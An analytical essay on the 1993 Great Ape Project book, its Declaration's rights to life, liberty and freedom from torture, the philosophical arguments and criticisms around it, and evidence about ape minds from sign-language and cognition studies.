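# The Great Ape Project (1993): The Book, the Declaration on Great Apes and Their Arguments

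## The 1993 book and what its Declaration demands

*The Great Ape Project: Equality Beyond Humanity* (1993) is a collection of essays on the moral and legal standing of apes, edited by the Italian philosopher Paola Cavalieri and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. It opens with a short manifesto, the Declaration on Great Apes. The signatories demand that chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans share with human beings the right to life, the protection of liberty and the prohibition of torture. Humans are also great apes, and the signatories use the term in that sense. In the 1993 text, "chimpanzees" includes bonobos, a separate species also known as pygmy chimpanzees.

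Fourth Estate published *The Great Ape Project* in London on 7 June 1993. Goldner (2023), in *30 Jahre Great Ape Project*, gives that day as the official founding date of the campaigning organisation of the same name, whose German branch he coordinates. St. Martin's Press published an American edition in January 1994. The 30 chapters have 34 authors from nine countries, and the editors added an epilogue. All the contributors endorsed the Declaration and gave up payment so that the royalties could go towards freeing captive apes and securing legal protection for all great apes.

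### Where the book came from

The British psychologist Richard Ryder, who wrote one of the chapters, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 by analogy with racism and sexism. It means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Singer made the word widely known in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued instead for equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. Under this principle, if a kick hurts a dog as much as it hurts a child, the dog's pain matters as much as the child's. The principle does not require treating the two alike in other respects, since a dog would not benefit from schooling, for example.

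The principle also does not apply only to apes. In *Should we breach the species barrier* (Singer and Malik, 1999), an exchange of letters with the writer Kenan Malik, Singer himself asked why he was prepared to restrict his campaign to them. In the preface to the 1993 book, Cavalieri and Singer had called extending equality to great apes a cautious step. There are relatively few great apes, so including them would disturb human life far less than including all mammals.

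Cavalieri founded the Milan journal *Etica & Animali* and edited it from 1988 to 1998, publishing work by Singer and the American philosophers Tom Regan and James Rachels. Losi and Bertuzzi, in *What is Italian Antispeciesism*, credit her and the journal with helping to spread the term "animal rights" in Italy. The book seems to have grown out of a plan for that journal. The American philosopher Steve Sapontzis (1993) recalls in his chapter, *Aping Persons*, that Cavalieri first asked him for "a little article on chimpanzees and 'human rights'" to run there. Singer wrote in the Taipei Times (2006) that he and Cavalieri founded the project in 1993 to win some basic rights for the other great apes, but work on the book must have begun earlier. In his chapter, *Great Apes and the Human Resistance to Equality*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson (1993) mentions a war then going on between Serbs and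 Croats and speaks of the Soviet Union in the past tense, so he must have written it in late 1991 or 1992.

The editors sought support from people who had watched apes for years or communicated with them, and from academics in many disciplines. Jane Goodall, who had observed chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania for more than thirty years, opens the book. The novelist Douglas Adams and the zoologist Mark Carwardine then describe meeting a gorilla. After reports from researchers who taught apes sign language, the biologist Richard Dawkins criticizes the habit of sorting animals into sharply separate kinds. Rachels argues that Darwinians should support equal treatment for other apes, and the legal scholar Gary Francione discusses legal personhood and property. The last chapters describe how humans treat apes in captivity and in the wild.

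In *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project*, Cavalieri (2015) grouped most of these arguments under relatedness and similarity. She granted that kinship has no direct ethical implications. In her account, kinship dispels the old view that a gulf separates humans from apes, and the case then rests on the claim that their minds are similar.

The contributors subscribed to the Declaration without having to agree about much else. Sapontzis found the focus on apes morally objectionable because it favours animals with human-like intellects over fish and lizards, which also have feelings. He supported the campaign anyway because he thought reformers have to work with the sympathies people already have.

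### The Declaration clause by clause

The Declaration begins, "We demand the extension of the community of equals to include all great apes." The community of equals is the moral community whose members hold certain basic, legally enforceable rights against one another. The signatories therefore want courts to be able to stop individual keepers and scientists from violating these rights, rather than relying only on their kindness. They list the three protections as "among" the community's principles, which leaves room for others.

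The equality that the Declaration demands allows for differences in treatment. The Great Ape Project's *GAP FAQ List* (1996) gives explicitly provisional answers about what the Declaration implies in practice. It quotes Singer's comparison with small children, who belong to the community of equals but cannot vote. Similarly, it makes good sense to demand trees for orang-utans to live in, though the same demand would be absurd for humans.

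**Life.** Nobody may kill a member of the community "except in very strictly defined circumstances, for example, self-defence". The Declaration gives no other example, so it does not settle whether a vet may euthanise a dying chimpanzee. Other killings plainly fall outside the exception. In 2007 a chimpanzee named Johnny was shot dead after escaping from his enclosure at Whipsnade, near London. By Cavalieri's account he was neither attacking nor threatening anyone, and no investigation followed. Under the Declaration, the person who shot him would have had to justify it, as they would after shooting a human being. Only humans have a duty not to kill under this clause. Chimpanzees sometimes kill one another in the wild, but the Great Ape Project rejected policing them as an unacceptable intervention in their lives, though it left room for occasional help in individual situations.

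The **liberty** clause is the longest and reads most like a statute. It forbids depriving members of liberty arbitrarily and gives anyone imprisoned without due legal process a right to immediate release. Members who have not been convicted of a crime, or who are not criminally liable, may be detained only if this is shown to be for their own good or necessary to protect the public from someone who would clearly be dangerous at large. Even then, they may appeal to a judicial tribunal, through an advocate if necessary. Many states detain psychiatric patients under similar rules. Because apes cannot be convicted of crimes, these rules cover every captive ape, and keepers must justify captivity on one of the two permitted grounds, which do not include public display or medical research.

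**Torture.** The Declaration on Great Apes defines torture as deliberately inflicting severe pain on a member "either wantonly or for an alleged benefit to others", and calls it wrong. The signatories allow no exception, however large the benefit. The definition does not cover a vet who causes pain for the ape's own sake, or a researcher whose procedure hurts only slightly.

Singer's support for a ban without exceptions is surprising, because he is a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone they affect. In Mètode's *Interview with Peter Singer* in 2022, he said while discussing a different right that rights are not the foundation of his view, and that whether society should recognise one depends on whether the results would be better or worse. If he applies the same reasoning to apes, he can support the ban as a rule that society should keep because of its results,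 without believing that no consequence could outweigh an ape's pain.

Sapontzis points out that the signatories call only one of their three principles a right, and call the others a "protection" and a "prohibition". He thinks rights suit intellectually sophisticated agents, and that other legal categories may fit apes better if they have the same force in a conflict. His observation is true only of the headings, since the liberty clause contains a right to release and a right of appeal. He also notes that the word "person" does not appear in the Declaration. The editors do use it in the preface, where they look forward to people accepting some nonhuman animals as persons, meaning beings with reason and self-awareness.

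### A laboratory chimpanzee and a zoo gorilla

Drawing on a chapter by David Cantor, Cavalieri describes chimpanzees who could spend their whole lives alone in laboratory cages measuring 1.6 by 1.6 by 2.1 metres. Researchers infected them with hepatitis or HIV, bled them, took biopsies and cut open their abdomens. The torture clause would end procedures that caused severe pain, and the life clause would end experiments that killed. Neither clause would forbid drawing a little blood. But the liberty clause would require the chimpanzee's release from the cage, because confinement there doesn't benefit the chimpanzee or, unless the animal is dangerous, protect the public. This would end almost all laboratory research on chimpanzees, painful or not.

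The Great Ape Project accepted that some apes with contagious diseases might never be able to live freely or in a group. It asked that they have suitable space and contact with other apes or humans, without touching. The organisation also takes credit for inspiring a programme on the American network ABC about Booee, a chimpanzee who had spent 14 years in a basement laboratory. Booee still remembered Roger Fouts, the researcher who had taught him sign language many years before. The programme led to the release of Booee and eight other chimpanzees from the laboratory to a sanctuary in California.

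Whether a gorilla should stay in a zoo depends on whether captivity can be for her own good. The Great Ape Project opposed keeping apes in places that exist mainly for the benefit of human onlookers. It wanted them to live free in a suitable habitat where possible, and otherwise in sanctuaries where they could withdraw from people as they pleased. It did not insist that every gorilla move. The decision has to take into account the available housing, the stress that human company causes her, and her bonds with her keepers. If she is one of the rare apes who would do better to stay, the zoo must put her interests first. If she chooses to show herself to visitors, there must be a sign telling them that they are looking at the last generation of great apes in zoo captivity.

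Breeding is acceptable only in sanctuaries large enough to give apes a great degree of freedom. Singer later allowed one exception, telling Mètode he would permit zoo breeding if a species had no other chance of survival.

The Great Ape Project has since reworded its demands. Its *World Declaration on Great Apes Rights* gives apes already in captivity a right to dignity, spacious quarters, company of their own kind and protection from commercial exploitation. It drops the right to release and the appeal to a tribunal. A generous zoo that did not exploit its gorillas for money might meet this standard, but to meet the 1993 one it would have to show that captivity was better for the gorilla herself.

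### Objections and the burden of proof

The signatories expected resistance and answered some objections in advance. Cavalieri and Singer and their contributors accept that apes cannot defend their own claims, and reply that human guardians should do so for them, as guardians already do for young children and people with intellectual disabilities. The Great Ape Project added that a guardian must have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The comparison shows that a being can hold rights without being able to plead for them, but it leaves the guardian with a great deal of power. The organisation would let guardians approve limits on an ape's fertility, although the Declaration has no clause on the matter. In *On the Rights of an Ape*, his review of the book for the magazine Discover, the biologist Daniel McShea asked who would act for the apes and whether rights to life and liberty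 would bring property rights with them. He saw such puzzles as a reason to start drafting workable laws.

Another objection is that human needs come first. The signatories concede that for at least three-quarters of humanity, human rights were no more than rhetoric. They answer that denying rights to apes will not help the poor and oppressed, and that apes might have to wait an extremely long time. They add that asking apes to wait already assumes that apes matter less, which is the point in dispute. This reply is convincing for the Declaration's clauses themselves, because refraining from killing, caging and torturing apes takes little away from poor people. It is weaker where apes and people need the same land. The Great Ape Project proposed protected territories where the rights of apes would no longer be subordinate to those of humans, perhaps under an international body like the one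 that once oversaw United Nations trust territories. Farmers at the edge of such a territory could lose land they need.

The signatories use the usual defence of medical research on apes as an argument against that research. If the aim is to learn about humans, the ideal experimental subject is a human, and everyone agrees that harmful research on unwilling humans is unethical. Apes are valuable in the laboratory because they closely resemble humans in body and mind but lack the protection that humans have. A defender of the research therefore relies on this resemblance to explain why the results are useful, but plays it down to justify the experiment.

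The argument is strongest for psychological experiments, which use apes because their minds resemble ours. It is weaker for hepatitis research, because a liver that reacts like a human liver is not evidence of a human-like inner life. The argument also doesn't remove the benefits of research on apes. McShea favoured basic protections for apes but found a complete end to medical research on them a difficult choice, at a time when many scientists expected that research to produce a cure for AIDS.

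Having given these answers, the signatories declare that anyone who defends the routine treatment of apes "must now bear the burden of proof". Similarly, in a civil court, the other side has to answer once a claimant has made out a case. If defenders of the treatment give no answer, the signatories conclude, it is arbitrary discrimination. Cavalieri defends the shift by pointing to a wider change in ethics. People once took hierarchy for granted and asked egalitarians to justify themselves, but now anyone who wants to rank one group below another has to give the reason. A critic can reply that this presumption has been accepted only for human beings, so applying it to apes assumes what the book sets out to prove. The burden shifts only if the contributors first establish the Declaration's central assertion, that the other great apes have mental capacities and an emotional life sufficient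 to justify their inclusion. That requires evidence about ape minds and an argument that having such minds entitles apes to equal basic rights.

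## The argument that great apes are owed equal basic rights

The Declaration moves from ape minds to ape rights in a single sentence. The Finnish philosophers Heta and Matti Häyry (1993), in *Who's Like Us?*, fill in the steps. They set out four premises and two conclusions:

1. Premise: people ought to treat moral equals equally.
2. Premise: beings are moral equals if their mental and emotional lives are at roughly the same level.
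3. Premise: humans and the other great apes are at roughly the same level in these respects.
4. Conclusion: people ought to treat humans and the other great apes equally.
5. Premise: nobody ought to kill, imprison or torture humans, except under certain specific conditions.
6. Conclusion: nobody ought to kill, imprison or torture the other great apes, except under the same conditions.

The Häyrys regard the rule of equal treatment for equals as a tautology. As in the Declaration, equal treatment need not be identical. For example, doctors give blood to patients who need it, but not to healthy passers-by or to adults who refuse it on religious grounds. The premise about killing, imprisoning and torturing humans is nearly as hard to dispute. Pacifists reject killing even in self-defence, and some critics of prisons reject locking up criminals, but whatever conditions a reader accepts for humans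 also apply to apes.

The claim that ape and human minds are at a similar level is mostly a scientific one, so the moral part of the argument depends on the further claim that beings with similar minds are moral equals.

The Häyrys' wording of that claim has a problem. They concede that adult apes are generally less intelligent and sensitive than average adult humans, but reply that the same is true of young children and many disabled people. If apes' minds only match those of children, which do not match those of adults, the comparison alone does not make apes the equals of adult humans. The argument works better with the premise that every being whose mind reaches a certain minimum has the basic rights, however far others exceed it.

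The Häyrys in effect adopt a low threshold of rudimentary self-awareness and the ability to suffer. A more demanding one, such as vivid self-awareness and conversation, would exclude infants and intellectually disabled people. Dolphins and pigs might also meet the low threshold, which the Häyrys do not find absurd. They suggest matching particular rights to particular mental abilities.

The Häyrys defend mental capacities as the standard for having rights mainly by attacking rival standards. If humans have special rights because humans created law and society, most humans lack those rights, since white adult men made most of the laws. If rights are a reward for useful work, people who cannot work lose them. If only those who have fought for rights can hold them, children have none. These objections cannot prove that mental capacities are the right standard, because the Häyrys may have overlooked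 a rival. They are least convincing about medical benefits. They hope that other methods can replace experiments on apes, but admit that the experiments may be irreplaceable. They then point out that slave-holders also lost out when slavery was abolished. That comparison works only if the experiments are unjust, which the Häyrys are trying to establish.

### Which differences matter

In *Why Darwinians Should Support Equal Treatment for Other Great Apes*, his chapter in Cavalieri and Singer's collection, James Rachels starts from Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Anyone who treats two individuals differently must therefore point to a relevant difference between them. Which differences are relevant depends on the treatment, so Rachels does not have to compare whole minds. Apes cannot read, which is a good reason not to offer them higher education, but no reason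 to cage or hurt them. A right to live freely would make no sense for a clam, because clams cannot act freely.

This supports the Declaration better than the Häyrys' premise does. A chimpanzee only has to be able to suffer to have a claim against torture; it doesn't have to match a human overall. However, Rachels claims slightly less than the Declaration. His third right is a right not to be caused "unnecessary suffering", and a researcher could call the suffering in a useful experiment necessary.

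Aristotle's principle does not specify which differences are relevant. Tom Regan tests several candidates in his chapter, *Ill-gotten Gains*, with a story about a heart specialist called Dr Ventricle. A reporter discovers that Ventricle spent fifteen years causing heart attacks in healthy "patients" to test drugs, and killed the survivors. Ventricle mentions only at the end that the patients were chimpanzees. Regan then asks readers who feel relieved to name the difference that justifies their relief.

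He argues that species alone cannot justify harming chimpanzees but not humans. If it could, the aliens from the film *E.T.* could hunt humans for sport, and humans would have no moral complaint. An immortal soul cannot justify it either. Even if humans have one and chimpanzees do not, it is unclear why this would make it acceptable to harm chimpanzees in the only life they have. Chimpanzees perhaps cannot give informed consent, but neither can young children. A doctor may force a spinal tap on a child to check for meningitis, because the procedure is for the child's sake, but may not cause a heart attack in the child for the sake of other patients.

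McGinn (1993), in *Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots*, attacks the assumption that human power over apes is part of the natural order. Children who grow up in comfort eventually realise that they might have been born poor or during a famine, and McGinn thinks social conscience begins there. People rarely apply the same thought to their species, except when watching films. In films about invading aliens, only distance had protected humanity. In vampire stories, people are a herd that others feed on. In the *Terminator* films, a self-conscious computer network builds robots to kill humans, and real people are safe from this only because their machines are not yet so advanced. Audiences side with the humans each time and do not think that the stronger side's power justifies what it does.

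McGinn's argument requires only that humans could have been the weaker species, so it isn't affected by the objection that no human being could have been born a gorilla. This premise is enough to defeat any argument from power. But it doesn't establish which rights apes have, because trout are also unlucky to share the world with humans. McGinn wants apes to have the rights "their intrinsic nature demands", and working those out requires looking again at what apes can feel and do.

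### The argument from marginal cases

To justify ranking all humans above all other apes, one needs a trait that every human has and no other ape has. According to the argument from marginal cases, no mental capacity meets this requirement. A high standard, such as the use of language, excludes some humans with severe intellectual disabilities, and any standard low enough to include every human also includes apes. Consistency then requires either extending those humans' protection to apes or taking it away from those humans. The contributors expect readers to find the second option unthinkable.

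Christoph Anstötz (1993), in *Profoundly Intellectually Disabled Humans and the Great Apes*, describes how this problem arose in his own field, special education. In 1973 the guidelines for special schools in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia required pupils to be able to handle objects purposefully and understand simple words or gestures. Later in the decade a ministerial order opened the schools to profoundly disabled pupils, and new guidelines in 1980 dropped the entrance requirements. Some of the new pupils showed no perceptible response to anyone. They did not fit the United Nations' description of human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience", and some educationalists resorted to the criterion of being born to a human.

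Anstötz finds this criterion psychologically strong but morally weak. He compares Pia, a pupil whom one researcher could not make contact with, to Julia, a chimpanzee who worked backwards through a series of locked boxes to find the key that led to a banana. He asks why painful experiments should be allowed on Julia but not on Pia, and he wants to protect both.

He compares the lowest range of ability in the school guidelines with the abilities of some of the most accomplished apes in captivity, so the comparison is lopsided. He also admits that claims about the inner lives of pupils like Pia are largely speculation, so failing to detect a capacity in them is weak evidence that they lack it. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that some humans with full rights have no more of the relevant capacity than apes do.

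The Häyrys' threshold faces a harder problem, because a person without even rudimentary self-awareness would fall below it and so have a weaker claim to life than a gorilla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes such implications as "a kind of philosophical blowback" from debates about animals and abortion. *The Great Apes and the Severely Disabled* rejects rational capacities as the test of moral status on similar grounds. It also rejects species membership, because that test wrongly puts every human above the apes. Anstötz avoids the problem by asking for equal respect for every need and interest, so Pia matters as much as Julia, whatever either of them can understand. But this is a different argument from the Häyrys', and it covers many animals besides apes.

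### Singer, Persson and Regan on why apes have rights

The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson (1993), in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, notes that the argument from marginal cases does not work against people willing to discriminate against disabled humans. He therefore looks for a reason why such discrimination is unjust, and finds Singer's equal consideration of interests insufficient.

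Persson uses one of Singer's own examples. Patient A is missing one leg and may lose a toe from the other foot. Patient B is about to lose a leg. There are medical supplies for only one of them. Losing a leg is worse than losing a toe, so Singer's principle favours B. This leaves B with two legs and A with one leg and a missing toe, whereas treating A would have left them with one leg each. Persson accepts that helping B may be right, but he is troubled that the principle always favours whoever gains more, even if the extra gain is tiny and that person is already far better off. The worse off usually gain more from help, as a hungry person gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so the principle usually favours them, but it does not guarantee this.

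Persson instead proposes a principle of justice under which everyone's lives should, as far as possible, be equally valuable to them, unless some deserve better lives than others. He thinks nobody does, because people act on desires and abilities that go back to their genes and early surroundings, which they did not control. If some decisions are partly uncaused, nobody controls the uncaused part either. Nobody chose their species, so justice also requires equality between humans and apes. A chimpanzee's life would then have to be as good for the chimpanzee as a human's is for the human, though this does not require giving them the same things.

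Persson admits that he cannot prove that only desert could justify inequality. On its own, his principle would also be satisfied just as well by making the fortunate miserable as by helping the unfortunate, so he adds a principle of benevolence and weighs it against justice when the two conflict. For example, he would not do everything possible to raise an ape's life to the human level if that would burden others too much.

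Regan rejects this kind of weighing. He assigns equal inherent value to every "subject of a life", meaning a being with experiences whose life goes well or badly for it, regardless of its use to others. A being's inherent value does not depend on its talent, happiness or popularity, and nobody may treat the being as a mere resource. Ventricle would still be wrong if his drugs worked and he killed the chimpanzees painlessly, because death deprives them of everything they would have had. A critic might accept that all such beings have inherent value but think that richer minds have more. Regan calls this arbitrary but offers little argument beyond the comparison with disabled humans.

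The theories differ over whether a fatal hepatitis experiment on one chimpanzee could be justified if it would save many people. Regan would forbid it. Singer and Persson would both have to weigh the chimpanzee's interests against the patients', though Persson would also count the injustice to the chimpanzee. Both could still support a legal ban because of its results, but only Regan's theory directly supports a prohibition regardless of the benefit. A reader can therefore accept the Declaration without deciding which theory is correct, but may end up with a less absolute version of it.

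### Critics on duties, kinship and disability

In *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project*, Cavalieri quotes and answers several critics. She is defending her own campaign, and some of her replies are better than others.

The primatologist Frans de Waal proposes responsibility as the relevant difference. Rights, he wrote in the New York Times in 1999, "are part of a social contract that makes no sense without responsibilities". He added that slaves could become full members of society but animals cannot. Cavalieri replies with a distinction drawn by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. If a chimpanzee has a right not to be tortured by a keeper, the keeper has a duty to the chimpanzee, but it does not follow that the chimpanzee has a duty to the keeper. The legal scholar Peters (2021) likewise says that legal rights give rise to duties in other people. Copyright in an essay, for example, obliges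 readers not to plagiarise it.

The reply succeeds against the general claim that rights require duties, since babies have rights and no duties. De Waal could say that babies will grow up to have responsibilities, but some humans never will. Singer's opponent Kenan Malik is more consistent. In the exchange he republished as *Human Rights and Animal Rights* (2013), he reserves rights for rational agents and says that severely disabled people have protections instead. This concedes much of the dispute, because if courts can enforce a person's protection from torture without asking anything in return, they could do the same for an ape, whatever the protection is called.

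De Waal also thinks it is "a big leap" to claim that only rights can secure decent treatment for apes. Ross's distinction does not answer this objection, which depends on how well strict welfare laws would protect apes.

The British philosopher Mary Midgley appeals to the bond between members of a species. In *Animals and Why They Matter*, she said that the preference for one's own species deserves "considerable respect". She later wrote, in 1994, that all social animals "naturally and necessarily make sharp, significant distinctions between themselves and everyone else". Cavalieri answers that people may also feel a natural preference for their own race, and that nobody would excuse rape or male dominance even if biologists showed them to be natural.

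These examples show that a preference can be natural and still be wrong, but not that this one is wrong. A defender of Midgley can say that species differ in ways that races do not. A better reply is to ask what the preference permits. Parents may feed their own children before a neighbour's, but they may not experiment on the neighbour's children to cure their own. A preference for humans could likewise justify rescuing a human before a gorilla without justifying the gorilla's captivity. Midgley may not have wanted to justify captivity, since Blumenau observes in *Animal Passions*, his review of her book, that she gives readers tools for thinking about animals without leading them all the way to specific decisions.

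The French philosopher Luc Ferry objects to comparing apes with disabled humans. As Cavalieri quotes him in English, such humans "will cease to be (or might cease, or might have not become)" merely "passive citizens", beings who are owed moral protection but cannot act morally themselves. Children and patients who may recover have a different future from a chimpanzee's. For people who will never recover, Ferry has only his last phrase, about what might have been, and their disability is a misfortune in a way that being an ape is not.

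Cavalieri replies that "fortuitous" could mean statistically unusual, but a baby in a rich country who catches a rare disease does not matter more than a baby in a poor country who catches a common one. It could also mean that someone is vulnerable through no fault of their own, but this is equally true of apes. She is right about basic rights, although misfortune may give a disabled person an extra claim to education or support because it has deprived them of something most people have. A chimpanzee with brain damage has also suffered a misfortune, but that is no reason to protect it from torture more strictly than a healthy chimpanzee.

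The anthropologists Jonathan Marks and Nora Ellen Groce object to making the comparison at all. In a 1997 letter to the New York Times, they accused the campaign of bringing apes and humans closer together by "dehumanizing those for whom human rights are often the most precarious". In *The Great Ape Project and Disability Rights*, Groce and Marks (2000) support humane treatment for apes but accuse the project's scholars of ignoring how society has defined and limited disabled people. They connect the comparison with eugenics.

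Cavalieri answers that a comparison with apes degrades someone only if apes are already degraded, and that the project compares apes first of all with humans in general. This reply is logically fair, but it does not address the risk. Many readers look down on apes, and some may resolve the inconsistency by lowering disabled people's standing, which would harm people who never asked to be part of the argument. The point about society also counts against Anstötz, whose evidence of what his pupils lacked came from schools that had only just begun to admit them. Brison, in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, shares the aim of raising animals' standing but argues that attaching lesser value to disabled people's lives does not achieve it.

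The contributors could make much of their case without comparing apes' abilities with those of some humans. They can use Rachels's rule to ask whether a gorilla suffers or wants to move freely without ranking any human being. The comparison becomes hard to avoid when a critic makes reason or responsibility a condition of having rights. Young children are then not a sufficient counterexample, because the critic can reply, as Ferry does, that children grow up.

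## The evidence about ape minds and kinship

The Häyrys' premise that humans and other great apes are at roughly the same mental level combines two claims that need different evidence. A few clear cases may be enough to show that chimpanzees can plan or deceive, but researchers have to compare the two species on the same tasks to show that chimpanzees do so as well as humans. Most of the evidence in the 1993 book is about whether apes have a capacity at all. Goodall (1993), the contributor who had watched apes longest, writes in *Chimpanzees – Bridging the Gap* that human intellectual abilities are far more sophisticated than those of even the most gifted chimpanzee. The Häyrys grant this too, and it does not weaken a case for basic rights that rests on a minimum level of mind.

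### Chimpanzees in the wild

Goodall opens her chapter with stories that seem to be about people, then reveals that the characters are chimpanzees at Gombe. In one story, a sickly child called Mel loses his mother in an epidemic, probably of pneumonia, and a teenager called Sam, whose real name was Spindle, looks after him. Spindle was not related to Mel and had not been close to Mel's mother. He often shared his food with Mel, usually carried him on long journeys and let Mel sleep beside him at night. Goodall thinks Mel would almost certainly have died otherwise. After about a year Gigi, an adult female with no offspring of her own, took over Mel's care.

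Spindle's mother had died in the same epidemic, and Goodall suggests that Mel perhaps filled an empty place in his heart. She and her colleagues observed the care, but the motive is a guess. Her general case for ape emotions is stronger. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains and nervous systems, so when chimpanzees behave as frightened or grieving humans do, they probably feel something similar. People infer each other's feelings in much the same way, since nobody can observe another person's sadness directly. The inference is safest for pain and fear and riskier for complicated states such as Spindle's supposed loneliness.

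Goodall's evidence about tools needs less interpretation. At Gombe, chimpanzees peel long, straight sticks and use them to pull army ants from their nests. In the Mahale Mountains, 100 miles to the south, chimpanzees do not eat army ants, though they are plentiful, but use small twigs to get carpenter ants out of nests in tree branches. Carpenter ants also live at Gombe, where chimpanzees ignore them, so the supply of ants cannot explain the difference. In West Africa, some groups crack hard-shelled fruits with a hammer and anvil, which nobody had seen an East African chimpanzee do. Goodall argues that chimpanzees learn by watching and imitating one another, so one animal's invention can become a local tradition.

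### Apes who learned signs

Apes cannot make the full range of human speech sounds, so researchers who wanted to talk with them turned to gestures from American Sign Language. The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught the chimpanzee Washoe, kept daily records of her signing and tested her under double-blind conditions. According to Anstötz, she understood 350 signs at age five and used about 150.

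Critics objected that Washoe had learned signs only because humans drilled her. *Chimpanzees' Use of Sign Language* (Fouts and Fouts, 1993) describes a study designed to answer this objection. Washoe had adopted a ten-month-old chimpanzee called Loulis. People used only seven signs in his presence and otherwise spoke English. After eight days with Washoe he began to imitate his first sign, and at fifteen months he was combining two signs. Washoe once took his hand and shaped it into the sign for food.

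Deborah Fouts later filmed Washoe, Loulis and three other chimpanzees by remote camera, with no humans present. In the first 15 hours of tape she found more than 200 instances of chimpanzees signing to one another. An earlier study, with observers present, had recorded over 5,200 instances. More than 88 per cent of those were about play, social interaction or reassurance, and only about 5 per cent were about food.

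Francine Patterson began teaching signs to the gorilla Koko in 1972, by shaping her hands and by demonstration. In *The Case for the Personhood of Gorillas*, Patterson and Gordon (1993) report that Koko had used about 1,000 signs correctly at least once and had a working vocabulary of a little over 500. She invented some signs and combined others into new names, such as "bottle match" for a cigarette lighter. In one test, Koko heard or saw a phrase such as "happy lady sleeping" and had to pick the matching picture. The tester did not know the answer. Koko was right on 48 per cent of the phrases with two or more elements, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

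Patterson also gave Koko intelligence tests made for children, and Koko scored about 80 on average. The tests compared her with children of her own age, not with adults. At five years and five months, she performed like a child of four years and eight months.

The orang-utan Chantek lived from the age of nine months with a small group of carers at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. Miles (1993), who led the project, reports in *Language and the Orang-utan* that Chantek learned about 150 signs. He once stole a pencil eraser, hid it in his cheek, then opened his mouth and signed "food-eat" as if he had swallowed it. His carers later found it in his bedroom. They caught him in a lie like this about three times a week. Miles argues that to deceive someone, Chantek had to see events from that person's point of view. But some of the lies may have a simpler explanation. Chantek often signed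 "dirty" to get into the bathroom, where he played with the washing machine, and he may only have learned that the sign got him in. Miles herself says there was not yet evidence that apes understand that others have beliefs like their own.

Chantek did as well on children's tests as a child of two or three, and he had some skills of older children. His scores and Koko's are the closest the signing researchers come to measuring apes' mental level, and they are similar to those of young children, with whom the Häyrys had also compared apes.

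### Nim and the critics

The psychologist Herbert Terrace ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim and came to doubt such projects. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), by Terrace, Petitto, Sanders and Bever, analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. At first these looked orderly, because Nim tended to put certain signs, such as "more", in a particular position. Videotapes then showed that most of what Nim signed followed from what his teacher had just signed, and that he interrupted his teachers far more than a child interrupts an adult. Films of other signing apes showed similar patterns.

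Contributors to the 1993 book reply on several points. The Foutses, citing Terrace's own book about Nim, say that his begging is unsurprising because his trainers withheld food and made him sign for it. Miles says that Chantek signed spontaneously and did not merely imitate his carers. Other critics had argued that an ape who seems to coin a name is only labelling two things in front of it. Patterson and Gordon answer that neither a bottle nor a match was present when Koko named the lighter.

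These are good replies to the charge that apes only copy and beg. The remote-camera evidence is the strongest, because no human was there to copy or beg from. But these replies do not show that apes use grammar, which would require evidence that they use the order of signs to change the meaning, as English speakers do with "Dar tickles Loulis" and "Loulis tickles Dar". Researchers now generally accept that the apes learned to communicate with signs, but not that they learned to build sentences as children do.

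They are also wary of translated conversations, and Koko's illustrate the problem. When Patterson asked her who she was, one of her answers was "polite me thirsty". Patterson and Gordon treat this as evidence of self-awareness because it contains "me". They also interpret Koko's sign for "knock" as "obnoxious" because the English words sound alike. An interpreter with this much freedom can find sense in almost anything. Patterson and Gordon acknowledge that the gorillas' signing can often be interpreted in other ways.

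The Declaration doesn't require apes to have grammar, so the failure to find it in their signing is not a reason to reject the three rights. But the doubts do make signing weaker evidence of an ape's inner life. After a car killed her kitten, All Ball, Koko saw a picture of a similar cat and signed "cry, sad, frown". When she was asked on another occasion where gorillas go when they die, she signed "comfortable hole bye". The meaning of the reply about death depends entirely on the translation. The evidence of grief is stronger, because Koko also cried shortly after she heard that the kitten was dead.

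### Mirrors, keys and evidence

Some experiments avoid the problem of translation because the ape only has to touch, point or choose. In the standard mirror test, researchers put a spot of dye on an anaesthetised ape's face. If the ape later looks in a mirror and touches the spot on its face, it has recognised the reflection as its own. Chimpanzees and orang-utans had passed by 1993, but six gorillas had failed.

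Patterson tested Koko without an anaesthetic. Over several sessions she wiped Koko's brow with a damp pink cloth, which on one occasion she had dipped in pink clown paint. Koko touched her brow about once per session when it was clean. When it was painted she touched it 47 times, and only after looking in the mirror. Patterson and Gordon suggest that strangers had inhibited the other gorillas. Koko had also grown up with mirrors, so her success shows that a gorilla can recognise herself, but not how many do. Human children use mirrors in this way by the age of two. Some philosophers hold that a right to life requires thinking about one's own future, which is much more than recognising one's own face.

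The German researcher Jürgen Döhl tested planning in Julia, the six-year-old chimpanzee in Anstötz's comparison. He set out two series of five locked, transparent boxes. One series ended in a box with a banana and the other in an empty box. Each box opened only with its own distinctively shaped key, which lay inside another box. Julia began with two open boxes, each holding one key, and had to choose between them. To choose correctly, she had to work backward from the banana, finding which key opened its box, which box held that key, and so on to the start. Anstötz, relying on Goodall's summary, reports that she could do this. A guess would be right half the time, so a single success would be weak evidence of planning.

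Recent experiments have also tested whether chimpanzees respond to the quality of their evidence. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, found that chimpanzees kept a belief about where food was when the evidence against it was weaker, and changed their minds when it was stronger. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), describes four such experiments. In two of them, 15 chimpanzees saw or heard evidence that food was in one of two places and chose one. They then received evidence for the other place and chose again. They switched significantly more often when the weak evidence had come first.

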